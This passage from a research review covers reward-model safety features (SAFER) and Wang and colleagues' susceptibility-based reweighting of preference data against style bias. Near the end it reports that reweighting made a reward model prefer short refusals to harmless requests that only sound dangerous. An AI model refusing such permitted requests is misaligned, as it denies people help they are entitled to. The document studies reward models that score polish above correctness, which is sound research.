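| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Largest reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Strongest safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Reversing the pairs with the strongest safety features lowered safety accuracy by about 20 points and left chat accuracy intact. The features therefore identify pairs that matter specifically for safety. A simpler method, such as searching for refusals by their wording, might also find such pairs, but the experiment did not include one for comparison.

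Removing the 4% of pairs that scored lowest on the safety features had a much smaller effect, raising accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. RewardBench has 740 safety pairs, so these gains amount to about 14 and 12 pairs and could be partly due to chance. The same method would work with features for length or Markdown, but *SAFER* applies it only to safety.

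These reward models learned only from safety data, yet they ranked general chat responses correctly about 89% of the time. They probably inherited much of this ability from the language model, although some of the safety pairs may also have taught them to prefer helpful answers.

Wang and colleagues changed the data to reduce the effect of style. Their method estimates a susceptibility for each training pair, which measures how giving that pair more weight would change the model's loss on a benchmark. They start from a trained reward model and sample many copies with slightly different weights. For a pair z and a benchmark loss φ, the susceptibility is

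χ_z = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

where ℓ_z is the loss on the pair, L is the average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the copies. If copies that fit z unusually well also do better on RM-Bench Hard, the covariance is positive and χ_z is negative, so more weight on z should lower the Hard loss.

The researchers calculated susceptibilities for 74,508 pairs in the Skywork data and chose weights for the pairs that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard. The weights averaged about 1. About 5% of pairs had negative weights, so the researchers swapped their labels. A second version used separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt. They then trained Gemma 2 9B again from the start.

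| Weighting of the pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| One target for all domains | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Separate targets by domain | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

With one target for all domains, the effect of richer style fell from 0.73 to 0.33 on the bell-curve calculation, while the effect of correctness hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.50. The reweighted data taught the model to give less weight to style but did not teach it to detect more errors. The gain on Hard is not an independent result, because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench to choose the weights. RewardBench 2 is a better check, though they also consulted it when choosing their settings.

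The averages combine domains with very different results. In chat, accuracy on Hard rose from 29.9% to 65.9% while Easy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%, so the model no longer favored either style overall. In code, reweighting the same pairs changed none of the three scores by more than a point. The original model scored only 52.2% on Normal in code, so it could barely tell working programs from buggy ones. The Skywork data may contain too few code pairs in which the plainer response wins, or the model may have had no better cue than style to use.

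Length alone does not explain the new weights. Pairs in which the preferred response was much longer tended to get less weight, but the correlation was only −0.23. When the researchers set weights by length alone, accuracy on Hard rose above accuracy on Easy, and performance on RewardBench 2 fell more. The pairs that got less weight included many from a source where an instruction-tuned model wrote the preferred responses and a base model wrote the rejected ones. A reward model can get such pairs right by recognising the more polished writer. These pairs look reasonable and help the reward model in general, but they help more on Easy than on Hard.

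As a side effect, accuracy on Easy fell by 44.1 points for harmless requests that only sound dangerous, so the model had begun to prefer short refusals to full answers. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, and more than a quarter had their labels swapped. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop to 13.3 points and kept the gain on Hard. The long answers in these pairs had taught the model not to refuse harmless requests, but the reweighting had treated them largely as examples of length bias.

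Wang and colleagues also used the weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B to train other models. Accuracy on Hard rose by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. Before the reweighting, Llama had learned from the same data to favor rich style about as strongly as the Gemma models did. It may have learned this preference from different pairs, in which case developers would have to calculate new weights for each family of models. The calculation for Gemma 2 9B took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips.
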